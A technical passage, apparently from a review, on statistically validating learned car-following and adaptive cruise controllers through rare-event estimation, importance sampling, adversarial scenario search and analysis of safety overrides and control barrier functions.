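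That answer is useful for modelling how a person normally drives but nearly useless for emergencies, because a distribution can stop changing before the data include any rare events. If a driver brakes very hard once in 1,000 hours, there is a 99.6% chance that 225 minutes of data contain no such braking, and the curves will converge without it. Wang and colleagues say they did not investigate rare events such as accidents. In the papers they surveyed, accident research collected data for about three years on average, while research on driver behaviour used less than five hours.

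### The chance of an unseen kind of event

Even a large set of recordings can miss a rare kind of event. If a kind makes up a share q of all events, the chance that n independent events include none of it is (1 − q)^n. For example, a kind that occurs once in 10,000 events has a 30% chance of being absent from FollowNet's 12,136 test events. De Gelder et al. and Betschinske et al. both cite a method by Hauer et al. that addresses this problem of undiscovered scenario types.

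A tester doesn't know q for kinds of event that nobody has listed. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, avoids this difficulty by using the kinds that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁/n

N₁ is the number of kinds of event seen only once, and n is the total number of events. If many kinds have been seen only once, there are probably others that have not been seen at all.

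In an invented example, a tester sorts 10,000 events into 60 kinds, 12 of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next event is of an unseen kind is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. If each event lasts 15 seconds, a car would meet an unseen kind about once every 3.5 hours of following.

The 0.12% is not a collision rate, because most of these new situations would be harmless. The 12 events that are the only ones of their kind provide some evidence about how the controller handles unusual situations, provided it did not train on them. If it avoided a collision in all 12, the upper confidence bound on its collision rate in such rare situations is 22%. Multiplying that bound by 0.12% gives 0.027%, close to the 0.03% that the rule of three gives for 10,000 events without a collision.

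The two results agree because both assume that future events come from the same traffic as the recordings. Neither covers snow if the recordings come from summer. The Good–Turing estimate also depends on how finely the tester sorts situations into kinds. With only five broad kinds, none would appear just once, and the estimate would be zero, which would be no more credible than a collision rate of zero.

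### Extrapolating from near misses

Recordings without crashes still contain near misses, and engineers can use extreme value theory to estimate from them how often a crash would occur. Sea wall designers use the same theory to estimate the highest water level in a century from ten years of measurements. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) applies it to rear-end collisions.

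The method needs a measure of danger with a definite value at which a crash happens or becomes unavoidable. One such measure is the brake threat number, the deceleration needed to avoid a collision divided by the hardest the car can manage. Behind a leader at constant speed, it is

b = Δv² / (2·g·b_max)

where Δv is the closing speed, g the gap and b_max the strongest possible braking. In Kesting and colleagues' emergency cut-in, b is 0.43 for a car that can brake at 8 m/s² and 1.16 for a controller limited to 3 m/s². Above 1, braking can't prevent the collision.

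The tester records the peak of b in each encounter and keeps only the peaks above a high threshold u. For a high enough threshold, these peaks approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, and the chance that a peak above u also exceeds x is

P = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how quickly the peaks thin out, and the shape ξ describes how heavy the tail is. Multiplying P at x = 1 by the number of peaks per kilometre gives an estimated collision rate. (Another version of the method divides the data into blocks of equal length and uses the maximum of each, but this wastes data when several extreme events fall in one block.)

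The result depends heavily on the shape. Suppose a test of 10,000 km has 250 peaks above 0.4, and σ is 0.06 (all invented). The estimated distance between collisions is then:

| Shape ξ | One collision every |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | never |
| 0 | 880,000 km |
| 0.1 | 41,000 km |

A limited set of near misses may not distinguish between these shapes, so an estimate without a confidence interval is worth little.

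The method has done reasonably well on real driving. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson applied it to a field test in which people drove 250,000 km, and the estimated collision frequency was plausible compared with statistics for rear-end crashes. Counting zero collisions over that distance would have shown only that the rate was below one per 83,000 km.

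But fitting the model to only a few of the most extreme events made the drivers look much safer than average. Åsljung attributes this to their training as test drivers. That may be right, but two ways of fitting the same data still led to different conclusions.

In *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson found that a measure based on the point where a collision becomes inevitable was more robust than one based on the collision itself. A likely reason is that drivers can influence events up to that point but not after it. Time to collision (TTC) reaches zero only at impact, so extrapolating it to zero includes the interval after a collision becomes inevitable, for which ordinary driving provides no data.

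Extrapolation also assumes that near misses and crashes belong to the same smooth process, as *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains. A driver who looks at a phone for four seconds may go straight from a safe gap to a crash, without the near misses that would have predicted it. Learned controllers may fit this assumption even less well, because a network can brake well for every closing speed in its training data and badly just outside that range. The peaks should also be independent and come from similar conditions, which is doubtful if ten come from one wave of braking.

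Still, this is easy to add to a replay test, since the simulation already calculates the required values. Betschinske and colleagues call the approach very promising but note that there are no criteria for choosing the measure.

The same mathematics can describe how extreme the situations themselves are. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the cut-ins where the entering vehicle is slowest relative to the car behind. A vehicle enters at less than 81% of that car's speed about once in 10 hours, and at less than 42% about once in 100 hours. The cut-in at 80 km/h in front of a car doing 110 km/h is at 73%, so a ratio that low should occur less than once in 10 hours. FollowNet's highD test lasts 7.8 hours, so it might not have included such a case even if its rules had allowed cut-ins.

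### Whether near-miss measures predict collisions

Extrapolation is useful only if the measure of danger is related to actual collisions. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several measures on 4-second windows from DeepAccident, a collection of simulated traffic scenes. About one in five windows contained a collision. The score in the table is the chance that a measure ranks a random window with a collision as more dangerous than a random window without one, so guessing would score 0.5.

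| Measure | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| RSS (responsibility-sensitive safety) | Compares the gap with a minimum safe distance from a formula | 0.529 |
| GSSM | Learned from ordinary driving | 0.567 |
| TTC, three versions | Time until contact | 0.646–0.685 |
| Lu and colleagues' method | Learned patterns of TTC and manoeuvres | 0.662 |
| Post-encroachment time | Time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it | 0.667 |
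| FutureRisk | Learned, but tied to a formula for the required safety time | 0.793 |

TTC does better than guessing, but not by much. Even its best version ranks the harmless window as more dangerous in nearly a third of the pairs. A learned measure isn't necessarily better, since GSSM is learned and did worse than TTC.

Luo and colleagues' FutureRisk has two advantages in this comparison. It was trained on other DeepAccident scenes, whereas GSSM was trained only on different data. It also evaluates a drive afterwards, using what happened next. DeepAccident includes turning and crossing traffic as well, so the scores may underrate TTC for one car following another in a lane.

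Predicting collisions and ranking near misses are also different tasks. When Luo and colleagues removed the part of FutureRisk's training that covered evasive manoeuvres, its score for predicting collisions rose to 0.821. But among collision-free drives, the correlation between its risk score and the severity of the evasive action fell from 0.28 to 0.08. A measure that predicts collisions well can therefore be poor at comparing two controllers that both have zero collisions.

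Luo and colleagues compared four driving planners on at most 15 short clips. In one clip, a planner called VAD had no collision within the 4 seconds, but it came within 3.4 m of another road user while closing at about 4 m/s, which left less than a second before contact at that speed. A replay event that ends in this state also counts as collision-free. Testers could easily identify such cases by reporting the gap and closing speed at the end of every event.

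### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that safety-critical events are too rare in ordinary driving data for a system to learn from or be tested on. For testing, they make the familiar argument that it would take hundreds of millions of miles. Their argument about learning concerns the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts a network.

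Training estimates the gradient by averaging over many samples. Suppose only a share ρ of them are safety-critical, and the rest contribute only noise that averages to zero. Liu and Feng show that setting the noncritical contributions to zero leaves the expected gradient unchanged and reduces the variance of the estimate to at most ρ times its original value. If ρ is one in a million, a learner that uses every contribution needs at least a million times as much data for the same precision. The proof assumes that an ordinary sample is as noisy as a critical one, which Liu and Feng consider realistic early in training.

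How much the rarity of dangerous events matters for ACC depends on the reward. A controller that learned about danger only from collisions would have very few examples to learn from. Zhu and colleagues' reward also penalises moderately low TTCs, which are common in recorded driving, so their controller had many examples of mild danger. Liu and Feng likewise want training to include near misses. Real emergencies are still rare, though, and a controller that has learned to slow down gently for a slower leader may not have learned to brake hard.

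Liu and Feng also blame the large number of variables in city driving, which makes rare events hard to simulate. This is much less of a problem for ACC, because a typical learned controller takes only three numbers as input, and a tester can cover their whole range fairly densely. The leader's future motion adds possibilities, but far fewer than pedestrians at a crowded junction do.

Liu and Feng proposed three remedies: training on the critical events, reasoning about rare events from ordinary ones, and making dangerous situations rarer with roadside sensors and communication between vehicles. The first has advanced the most. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites dense reinforcement learning, in which Feng, Liu and colleagues train on safety-critical moments and leave out uneventful ones. It also cites TeraSim, which generates traffic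 to uncover unanticipated unsafe events. Importance sampling of dangerous situations is older, but Liu and Feng note that it works best for short scenes with few vehicles.

Another answer is to split the collision rate by situation, much as Vaicenavicius and colleagues did for stationary objects. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method by de Gelder and colleagues that does this. With λ_k as the number of times per hour that situation k occurs, and p_k as the chance of a collision in it,

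collisions per hour = Σ λ_k · p_k

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* reports 291 approaches to a slower vehicle in 63 hours of driving, or 4.6 per hour. If a controller replayed all 291 without a collision, the upper bound on its collision rate would be 0.048 per hour, no better than the bound from 63 hours of driving without a collision. But if it also avoided collisions in 30,000 realistic variations generated by a tester, the bound for this situation would fall to one collision in about 2,200 hours.

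The 63 hours of recordings are then needed only to estimate how often such approaches occur and how they vary, which takes far less driving than waiting for a crash. The sum still omits any situation not on the list. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the alternatives they reviewed can fully replace driving on real roads.

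## Searching for rare collisions

A tester with a realistic model of how leaders drive could simulate ordinary traffic until the controller has had enough collisions to give a reliable rate. Each simulated run takes little compute, but a good controller would need an impractical number of them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make collisions common in the test while still being able to estimate how rare they are on the road.

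### The error of plain simulation

Let p be the probability of a collision in one run. After n independent runs, the estimate of p is the number of collisions divided by n, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For small p, the error as a share of p is therefore

relative error ≈ 1/√(np)

In n runs with collision rate p, the expected number of collisions is np, so the relative precision of the estimate depends only on how many collisions the tester sees. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 collisions. If the true rate is one in a million, that takes about 100 million runs, or nearly 48 years of continuous driving at 15 seconds per run. Being within 10% of the true rate with 95% confidence takes about 384 million runs.

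Estimating the collision rate with the same relative precision takes ten times as many runs for a controller that is ten times safer.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous leader behaviour more common in the test and then corrects for it. Let f(x) be the probability of leader behaviour x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. I(x) is 1 if the controller collides behind such a leader and 0 if it does not. The collision rate in traffic is

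p = Σ I(x)·f(x) = Σ I(x)·[f(x)/q(x)]·q(x)

The second form multiplies and divides by q(x), which changes nothing. But it is now an average over behaviour drawn from the test distribution, so the tester can estimate it from n test runs:

estimate of p = (1/n) Σ I(x_i)·w(x_i), with w(x) = f(x)/q(x)

Each collision counts with a weight w, which is its probability in real driving divided by its probability in the test. If the test makes a lead vehicle's behavior 1,000 times as common as it is in real driving, a collision behind that vehicle counts as one thousandth of a collision.

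In the invented example below, a tester sorts leaders by how hard they brake and simulates 10,000 runs.

| Leader's braking | Share in traffic | Share in test | Weight | Runs | Collisions | Contribution to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 98.99% | 10% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm | 1% | 40% | 0.025 | 4,000 | 1 | 2.5 per million |
| Hard | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 | 5,000 | 40 | 0.8 per million |

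The controller collided in 41 of 10,000 runs, or 0.41%, but the estimated rate in traffic is 3.3 per million. Plain simulation would probably have produced no collisions in 10,000 runs.

A replay test can't use this method directly, because a recorded event doesn't come with a probability. The tester first has to fit a random model of the leader to the recordings.

### How the estimate can go wrong

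In the example, the single collision behind a firmly braking leader contributes three times as much to the estimate as the 40 collisions behind hard-braking leaders combined. If the true collision rate for firm braking is one in 4,000, there is a 37% chance that the test produces no such collision, and the estimate then falls to 0.8 per million, a quarter of the true value. The results would not reveal this error, because the 40 remaining collisions have equal weights and the relative error would appear to be only about 16%.

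This danger is greatest for controllers whose weaknesses nobody can identify in advance. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) warn that importance sampling can underestimate the failure rate of learning-based systems without any diagnostic revealing the error. They propose using a neural network to learn which situations lead to failure, then estimating a bound on the failure rate.

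A wrong traffic model also makes the estimated collision rate wrong. If hard braking is five times as common as the tester assumes, its contribution is 4 per million rather than 0.8. Running more simulations doesn't correct this error, because it only makes the estimate for the wrong traffic more precise.

### Accelerated evaluation of car following

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, applied importance sampling to car following and knew of no earlier study that had done so. (This is not the Zhao who worked on conservative Bayesian inference.) They extracted 163,332 car-following events from 1.3 million miles (2.1 million km) of driving in the Safety Pilot programme. Each event lasted more than 50 seconds and included no cut-ins or lane changes.

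They used the events to fit a random model of the leader. Every 0.3 s, the leader's next acceleration is

a(k + 1) = h₀ + h₁·a(k) + h₂·v(k) + u

where v is the leader's speed and u is a random term from a normal distribution. The fitted h₁ is 0.85, so the leader mostly continues what it was doing. The follower was a conventional controller that aimed for a headway of 2 s.

When Zhao and colleagues made the random term more variable by drawing it from a uniform distribution, a million runs gave no usable crash rate. Random changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out, so the follower could usually avoid a crash. A crash requires a particular sequence of accelerations, so they calculated the most probable sequence of random terms that would cause a crash at each moment when one could happen. In each accelerated run, they picked one of these moments at random and shifted the leader's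 average behaviour towards the matching sequence.

They then counted how many runs each method needed to get within 20% of the rate at 80% confidence.

| Event | Plain runs | Accelerated runs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 430 million | 3,840 | 112,000 times |
| Moderate or worse injury | 420 million | 3,100 | 135,000 times |
| Gap below 30 feet (9 m) | 1.07 million | 3,260 | 328 times |

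The accelerated method needed about 3,000 to 4,000 runs for each type of event, so it reduced the number of runs most for the rarest events. Zhao and colleagues plot the crash rate without stating it, but the number of plain runs implies about one crash in 10 million runs. The two methods converged to the same rate, which is good evidence that the weighting was correct.

The accelerated runs also showed how this controller fails. The leader speeds up and the gap grows. The follower accelerates to catch up, and the leader brakes hard just as the follower overshoots. Zhao and colleagues point out that this pattern was missing from both the ISO tests and those of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme.

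The estimated crash rate is probably too low for real traffic because the modeled leader almost never brakes hard. With the fitted values, the leader's acceleration has a standard deviation of about 0.75 m/s². Braking at 5 m/s² is more than six standard deviations from the average and would happen about once in several million hours of driving. American drivers have a police-reported crash about every 530,000 miles, or roughly every 11,000 hours at 80 km/h, and they surely brake hard more often than they crash. Zhao and colleagues also averaged the measured accelerations over 16 readings, or 1.6 s, which lowers the peaks of short, sharp braking. Plain simulation with the same leader model would have the same bias, so the agreement between the two methods isn't evidence against it.

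The calculation also relied on simple equations for the follower. A neural network controller has no such simple equations, so the tester needs another way to find the dangerous sequences.

### Training the traffic to be dangerous

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find rare collisions. They trained the vehicles around the tested car to choose when to make a dangerous move. These vehicles drive as people do most of the time, but at selected moments one of them is more likely than usual to brake or cut in. The reward penalises crashes that have large importance weights, because large weights make the estimated collision rate imprecise.

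Because of Liu and Feng's "curse of rarity", Feng and colleagues trained only on critical moments. In a simpler task, where the other vehicles only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of time steps from the training data. A network trained on all the data failed to learn the task.

The method was tested on a simulated two-lane highway, in runs of 400 m. The tested car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs in the dangerous traffic and in 1.58 of every 10 million in ordinary traffic, so it crashed about 20,000 times as often in the dangerous traffic. After weighting, the crash rate from the dangerous traffic agreed with the rate from ordinary traffic. Estimating the ordinary rate to within 30% took about 91,000 runs on average in the dangerous traffic, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic.

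The agreement is a rough check, because at that rate the 234 million runs of ordinary traffic contain only about 37 crashes. An error of 20% could easily have gone undetected.

A tester should not judge a method by how many crashes it causes, because it can become very good at causing one kind of crash while missing others that matter more in traffic. In one version of the training, the other vehicles gathered their training data with the same behaviour they were learning. The raw crash rate rose sharply during training, but the weighted estimate came out too low.

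Feng and colleagues also tested a real Lincoln MKZ, running open-source self-driving software, among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. The crash-rate estimate reached the same 30% precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, where ordinary virtual traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. Unlike a replay test with a simulated car, this test included the delays of real brakes. But the method still depends on a model of ordinary traffic, and their model varied the other vehicles and the road layout but not the weather.

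### Weights can reverse a comparison

The two safeguards in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) show how much weighting can change a result. Besides the braking-only test described earlier, the paper reports two tests in which the safeguards could also change lanes. The rule-based safeguard plans for the worst-case behavior of other vehicles. The learned safeguard simulates possible futures and intervenes when the car's own driving looks riskier than the alternatives. Each combination drove 15,000 runs of up to 30 seconds among aggressive drivers, whose desired headways were 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

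| The car's normal driving | Safeguard | Collisions per 1,000 km, aggressive traffic | Collisions per million km, after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | Rule-based | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| Stays in its lane | Learned | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Changes lanes | Rule-based | 14.4 | 2.2 |
| Changes lanes | Learned | 10.6 | 1.4 |

(The figure of 8.2 is probably a misprint, because 66 collisions in 7,194 km is 9.2 per 1,000 km.)

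The learned safeguard had fewer collisions in every comparison. But the car that changes lanes had the highest collision rates in aggressive traffic and the lowest after weighting. According to the study, this is because the car moves into emptier lanes, which helps it in ordinary traffic. A tester who compared only the raw rates would have wrongly rejected the lane-changing car.

The reversal also means that there is no single conversion factor. For the rule-based safeguard, weighting lowered the collision rate by a factor of about 2,000 when the car stayed in its lane and about 6,500 when it changed lanes.

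The weighted rates have no error ranges, and each is based on only 43 to 106 collisions. Even if all the weights were equal, 43 collisions would give a relative error of 15%, and unequal weights make it larger. The difference between 4.1 and 2.4 may well be real, but the difference between 2.4 and 2.2 is too small to distinguish from chance.

### Looking for any failure at all

Some testers only want to know whether a controller can fail, not how often. *D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) calls this falsification, which means looking for one counterexample that proves a system violates a safety rule. The paper applies it to a line of cars using ACC behind a malicious driver, who chooses the throttle or brake at every moment. The driver tries to make the cars behind crash into each other without hitting the driver's own car.

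The search program picks a driving pattern, simulates it and calculates a score for how close the cars came to breaking the rule. It then uses the scores so far to pick the next pattern. Because near misses guide the search, it can find a collision that random traffic would almost never produce.

A single collision found this way disproves a claim that the controller can never collide. It can't be used to estimate how often the controller would collide, because the program looked for the worst case regardless of its probability. A search that finds no collisions is encouraging, but it doesn't give an upper confidence bound on the collision rate. That bound assumes runs drawn at random from traffic, and here each run depends on the ones before it.

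The percentage of a search's scenarios that end in a collision depends on the search method, so it doesn't measure the car's collision rate. *Teach-to-Crash*, which uses language models to write scenarios, compares its method with two others on the same simulated car and map, with a target speed of 60 mph (97 km/h). The car collided in 91% of the scenarios from the *Teach-to-Crash* method, and in 52% and 78% of those from the other two.

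Weighting can't turn these percentages into a collision rate for real traffic, because it would require the probability of each scenario both in the search and in real driving. The language model adapts its scenarios to earlier results, and nobody has measured how often two drivers would box in a car in exactly these ways.

### A grid of braking levels

*Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) covers dangerous situations systematically instead of searching for them. In its 40,000 runs, the braking levels of the vehicles ahead and behind are evenly spaced from 0 to 7.5 m/s². The learned controller had a success rate of 99%, compared with 36.77% for a baseline that combines ACC with emergency braking.

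These percentages are not collision rates in real traffic either. In 35% of the runs, the vehicle ahead brakes harder than 5 m/s², far more often than on any real road. The test also counts any gap below 2 m as a collision, so some of the recorded collisions are near misses.

The comparison gives the learned controller an advantage. The baseline brakes at full strength once the time to collision (TTC) drops below 1.4 s and ignores the vehicle behind. The learned controller receives that vehicle's position and speed, and was trained on emergency stops with a vehicle close behind. The result is therefore good evidence that information about the vehicle behind helps when three vehicles brake together, but weaker evidence that a learned controller beats a hand-written one, because a hand-written controller could use the same information.

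This test would be much easier to convert into a rate than the language model's scenarios, because the test probability of every combination is known. A tester would only need to measure how often each pair of braking levels occurs in traffic, multiply that by the share of that pair's runs that failed, and add up the results. The 40,000 runs cover only 400 combinations, because each pair was repeated 100 times.

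### Avoidable and unavoidable collisions

A search that rewards collisions will also find collisions that no controller could have prevented, such as when a vehicle swerves into the car's path a few metres ahead. The braking study deals with this by dividing the number of collisions by the number of cases in which the vehicles ahead and behind left enough room between them.

*Teach-to-Crash* uses a rule of thumb. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any point in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 m of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The stopping distance is

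d = v²/(2 · 6.5) + 1.5

where v is the car's speed in m/s, 6.5 m/s² the assumed braking and 1.5 m a safety margin. The study describes these numbers as its own choices, not validated values.

At a target speed of 60 mph, 91% of scenarios ended in a collision, and 39.8% of those collisions were avoidable. At about 48 mph, the collision rate was almost the same, at 90%, but 80.3% of the collisions were avoidable. This large difference can't be seen from the collision rate alone. Part of it may come from the formula, since the stopping distance falls from 57 m to 37 m at the lower speed.

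The rule needs changing before it is applied to ACC. ACC can't steer, so free space to the side doesn't help it. The formula also treats the vehicle ahead as stationary. At 60 mph, a headway of 2 s is a gap of 54 m, which is less than the required 57 m. The rule could therefore class a collision as unavoidable even if the controller was following at a sensible distance and failed to brake.

The two-second window creates a different problem. If a controller follows at a headway of 0.3 s and the leader brakes hard, the collision may be unavoidable by then, but only because the controller was following so closely. A fairer check for ACC would be to repeat the whole event with a controller that keeps a reasonable headway and can use the car's full braking. If that controller also collides, the collision was probably unavoidable.

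### From a failure region to a probability

Searching and estimating work well together, because the search can find the dangerous region and importance sampling can then measure it. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) do this for ACC in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. They calculated a safe set of conditions, from which the follower should always be able to avoid the leader, assuming the car can brake at 8 m/s². They then tested this set in a simulation with braking of only 3 m/s².

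A statistical model learned from simulations which starting conditions lead to collisions, focusing on the conditions where its predictions were least certain. The failures lay in a thin strip along the edge of the supposedly safe set. The method then drew extra samples from that strip and weighted them to correct for the oversampling. Its upper bound approached the true failure probability much faster than a bound from plain sampling.

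That probability was 0.845%, according to a check with 100 million plain runs. Dietrich and colleagues drew the starting conditions uniformly from the safe set, whereas drivers spend most of their time in some parts of it and hardly any in others. The figure therefore shows what fraction of the safe set's area was wrong for the weaker brakes, not how often the car would collide in car-following events. Converting it to a collision rate would take a measured distribution of gaps and speeds.

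Their method also protects against the missed-region problem. Only a share α of the samples comes from the suspected failure region, and the rest come from the ordinary distribution, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). If half the samples are ordinary, the largest possible weight is 2, compared with 9.9 in the invented example. In a second test, with a simulated drone, the learned region missed some of the failures. The bound of 1.38% was still above the true probability of about 1.37%, but it was only slightly tighter than the 1.43% from plain sampling.

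With this protection, an accelerated test that finds no collisions can put a weaker limit on the collision rate in traffic than an ordinary test of the same size that also finds none. When half the samples are ordinary, their formula gives a 95% upper bound of about 17/n after n runs without a collision, compared with 3/n for plain simulation. Applying the rule of three to the ordinary half alone gives a tighter bound of 6/n. Importance sampling saves so many runs only when there are collisions to measure, because it relies on ones that the tester already knows how to provoke.

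## Safety overrides and proofs of collision avoidance

Some collision-free results come from tests that combined a learned controller with a safety override. *A Multi-Objective Adaptive Car-Following Framework for Autonomous Connected Vehicles* (Tayab, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports zero collisions for a DDPG controller on highD, but its simulation included a fixed rule that replaces the network's command when the gap is too short. The result therefore applies to the network and the rule together, and the rule may be the main reason for it.

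### Zero collisions with a braking rule

Tayab and colleagues used 12,541 highD events, nearly the same set as in FollowNet. Their network has the same inputs and acceleration limits as Zhu and colleagues' controller, so it can't brake harder than 3 m/s². The reward penalises a TTC below 4 s and also includes terms for headway, fuel use and jerk. They compared the controller with the recorded human drivers and with a model predictive controller (MPC) that had the same acceleration limits. The average TTC was 8.45 s for the learned controller, 6.12 s for the humans and 5.67 s for MPC.

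The paper gives two accounts of how the events were split. In both, 70% were for training, but the rest were either divided equally between validation and testing or all used for testing. The test therefore had about 1,880 or 3,760 events, which puts the upper confidence bound on the collision rate at 0.16% or 0.08% per event. If the test had 3,760 events, they may include those that Tayab and colleagues used to choose their best model.

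The override compares the gap with a safe distance, calculated from the follower's speed v and the leader's speed v_L:

d = v · 1 s + (v² − v_L²)/(2 · 3 m/s²)

If the gap is shorter than d, the car brakes at 3 m/s². Otherwise it follows the network's command. Tayab and colleagues describe the rule mainly as a backup for early training, when the network still drives badly. But they also write that it was active "during the training and evaluation".

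This rule could probably have produced the zero-collision result without the network. If a tester replaced the network with the constant-speed controller from Bhattacharyya and colleagues' test and left the rule on, the car would hold its speed until the gap fell below d, then brake at 3 m/s². As long as the leader never braked harder than that, the car would stop in time, because d includes a second of reaction time that the simulated car doesn't need. The only exceptions would be events that begin with the gap already far too short. Tayab and colleagues state that accelerations in the recorded events stay between −3 and 3 m/s², so there may have been few events, or none, in which avoiding a collision depended on a good network.

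An ablation, which repeats a test with one component removed, would show how much each part contributed. Four runs on the same events would be enough:

| Controller | Override | What the number of collisions would show |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | On | How safe the combination is (the published zero) |
| Trained network | Off | How safe the network is alone |
| Constant speed | On | Whether the rule is enough without a network |
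| Constant speed | Off | How many events require any response |

If the override was active in training, the network's commands had no effect at short gaps, so it had little chance to learn what to do there. When tested without the override, it could then do worse than a network that had trained without it. A fair ablation would include both networks. Tayab and colleagues compared training with and without the override, and the reward levelled off sooner with it. That comparison measures the speed of learning, but the number of collisions without the override would be more informative.

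### Counting activations

Tayab and colleagues report that the controller commanded −3 m/s² in 2.14% of cases, which they describe as safety overrides. But −3 m/s² is also the strongest braking the network can command without an override, so the 2.14% may include some of the network's own commands.

It is also unclear what counts as a case. If each case is a time step, the car braked at 3 m/s² for 77 seconds of every hour. Elsewhere, the paper reports 1.2 harsh braking events per hour in stop-and-go traffic. Each event would then have to last about a minute, but a car travelling at 120 km/h stops in 11 seconds when braking at 3 m/s². Either harsh braking means braking harder than 3 m/s², or the two figures come from different traffic, or a case is not a time step.

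If a case is an event, the figure is more useful. In the 97.86% of events with no such command, the rule never acted, so the network avoided a collision by itself. In the remaining 2.14%, the network might have collided without the rule. Its own collision rate in this test would then be between 0 and 2.14%, which is a much weaker result than zero collisions.

A tester could narrow this range by recording the network's own command each time the rule activates. If the network was already braking at 3 m/s², the rule changed nothing. If it was braking less, the tester can restart the simulation from that moment with the rule off and see whether the cars collide. This takes very little computing and gives the number of collisions the rule prevented.

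### Deriving the safe distance

The formula for the safe distance comes from comparing where the two cars stop. During a reaction time t_r, the follower travels v·t_r. It then brakes at b and travels another v²/(2b). The leader, braking at b_L, travels v_L²/(2b_L). The follower stops behind the leader if the gap is at least

d = v·t_r + v²/(2b) − v_L²/(2b_L)

Tayab and colleagues set the reaction time t_r to 1 s and both braking rates to 3 m/s². If both cars are driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h), each needs 150 m to stop. The two braking distances cancel, so the required gap is the 30 m that the following car travels during the reaction time.

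But a real car can brake at 8 m/s² or more on a dry road. Suppose the leader does so when the gap is exactly 30 m, and the follower immediately brakes at its limit of 3 m/s². The leader slows down by 5 m/s more than the follower every second, so the gap after t seconds is

g(t) = 30 − 2.5t²

The gap reaches zero after about 3.5 s. By then the leader has slowed to 2.3 m/s and the follower only to 19.6 m/s, so they collide at a closing speed of about 17 m/s (62 km/h). This calculation assumes that the follower brakes immediately. With its one-second reaction time, they would collide after 3 s, at a closing speed of 18 m/s.

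The table shows the safe distance for other braking rates, with both cars at 30 m/s and a reaction time of 1 s.

| Leader's braking (m/s²) | Follower's braking (m/s²) | Safe distance | Headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 30 m | 1.0 s |
| 8 | 8 | 30 m | 1.0 s |
| 8 | 6 | 49 m | 1.6 s |
| 8 | 3 | 124 m | 4.1 s |

The difference between the two cars' braking rates matters much more than how high the rates are. A follower limited to 3 m/s² would need a headway of over 4 s to be safe behind a leader that can brake at 8 m/s², and few drivers would accept that. It is easier to let the override use the car's full braking, even if the network can't. A replay test would not reveal the problem if none of the recorded leaders braked harder than 3 m/s².

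Comparing stopping positions can also miss a collision when the follower can brake harder than the leader. Althoff, Maierhofer and Pek give an example in *Provably-Correct and Comfortable Adaptive Cruise Control*. The follower is doing 40 m/s and can brake at 10 m/s², while the leader is 20 m ahead, doing 20 m/s and braking at 3 m/s². Measured from the follower's starting point, the follower would stop at 80 m and the leader at 87 m, so the comparison indicates no collision. But the follower hits the leader after 1.3 s, while both are still moving, with a closing speed of 11 m/s. Comparing stopping positions is sufficient only if the leader can brake at least as hard as the follower. Otherwise the tester has to check the gap throughout the manoeuvre.

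### Control barrier functions

The override in the Tayab study leaves the network in full control when the gap is just above the safe distance and brakes the car at 3 m/s² when the gap is just below it. Going from steady speed to that braking within one time step of 0.1 s means a jerk of 30 m/s³, three times the limit that Han and colleagues set for their simulated cars.

A control barrier function makes the transition gradual. It is a measure h of the remaining safety margin, such as the gap minus the safe distance, and the car is in a safe state as long as h is at least zero. The override limits how fast the margin may shrink:

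dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

With γ = 0.5 per second, a margin of 10 m may shrink at up to 5 m/s, a margin of 2 m at up to 1 m/s, and a margin of zero not at all. If the car always satisfies this condition, the margin never becomes negative.

The condition translates into a limit on acceleration. The simplest case is a minimum headway T, where h = g − T·v. The margin then changes at a rate of v_L − v − T·a, and solving for the acceleration a gives

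a ≤ [v_L − v + γ(g − T·v)]/T

Suppose the follower is travelling at 30 m/s, the leader is travelling at 28 m/s, and T = 1 s. With a gap of 40 m, the follower may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². At 34 m it may hold its speed but not accelerate, at 32 m it must brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 30 m it must brake at 2 m/s² or more. The override applies the lower of this limit and the controller's own command, so it has no effect when the command is already within the limit.

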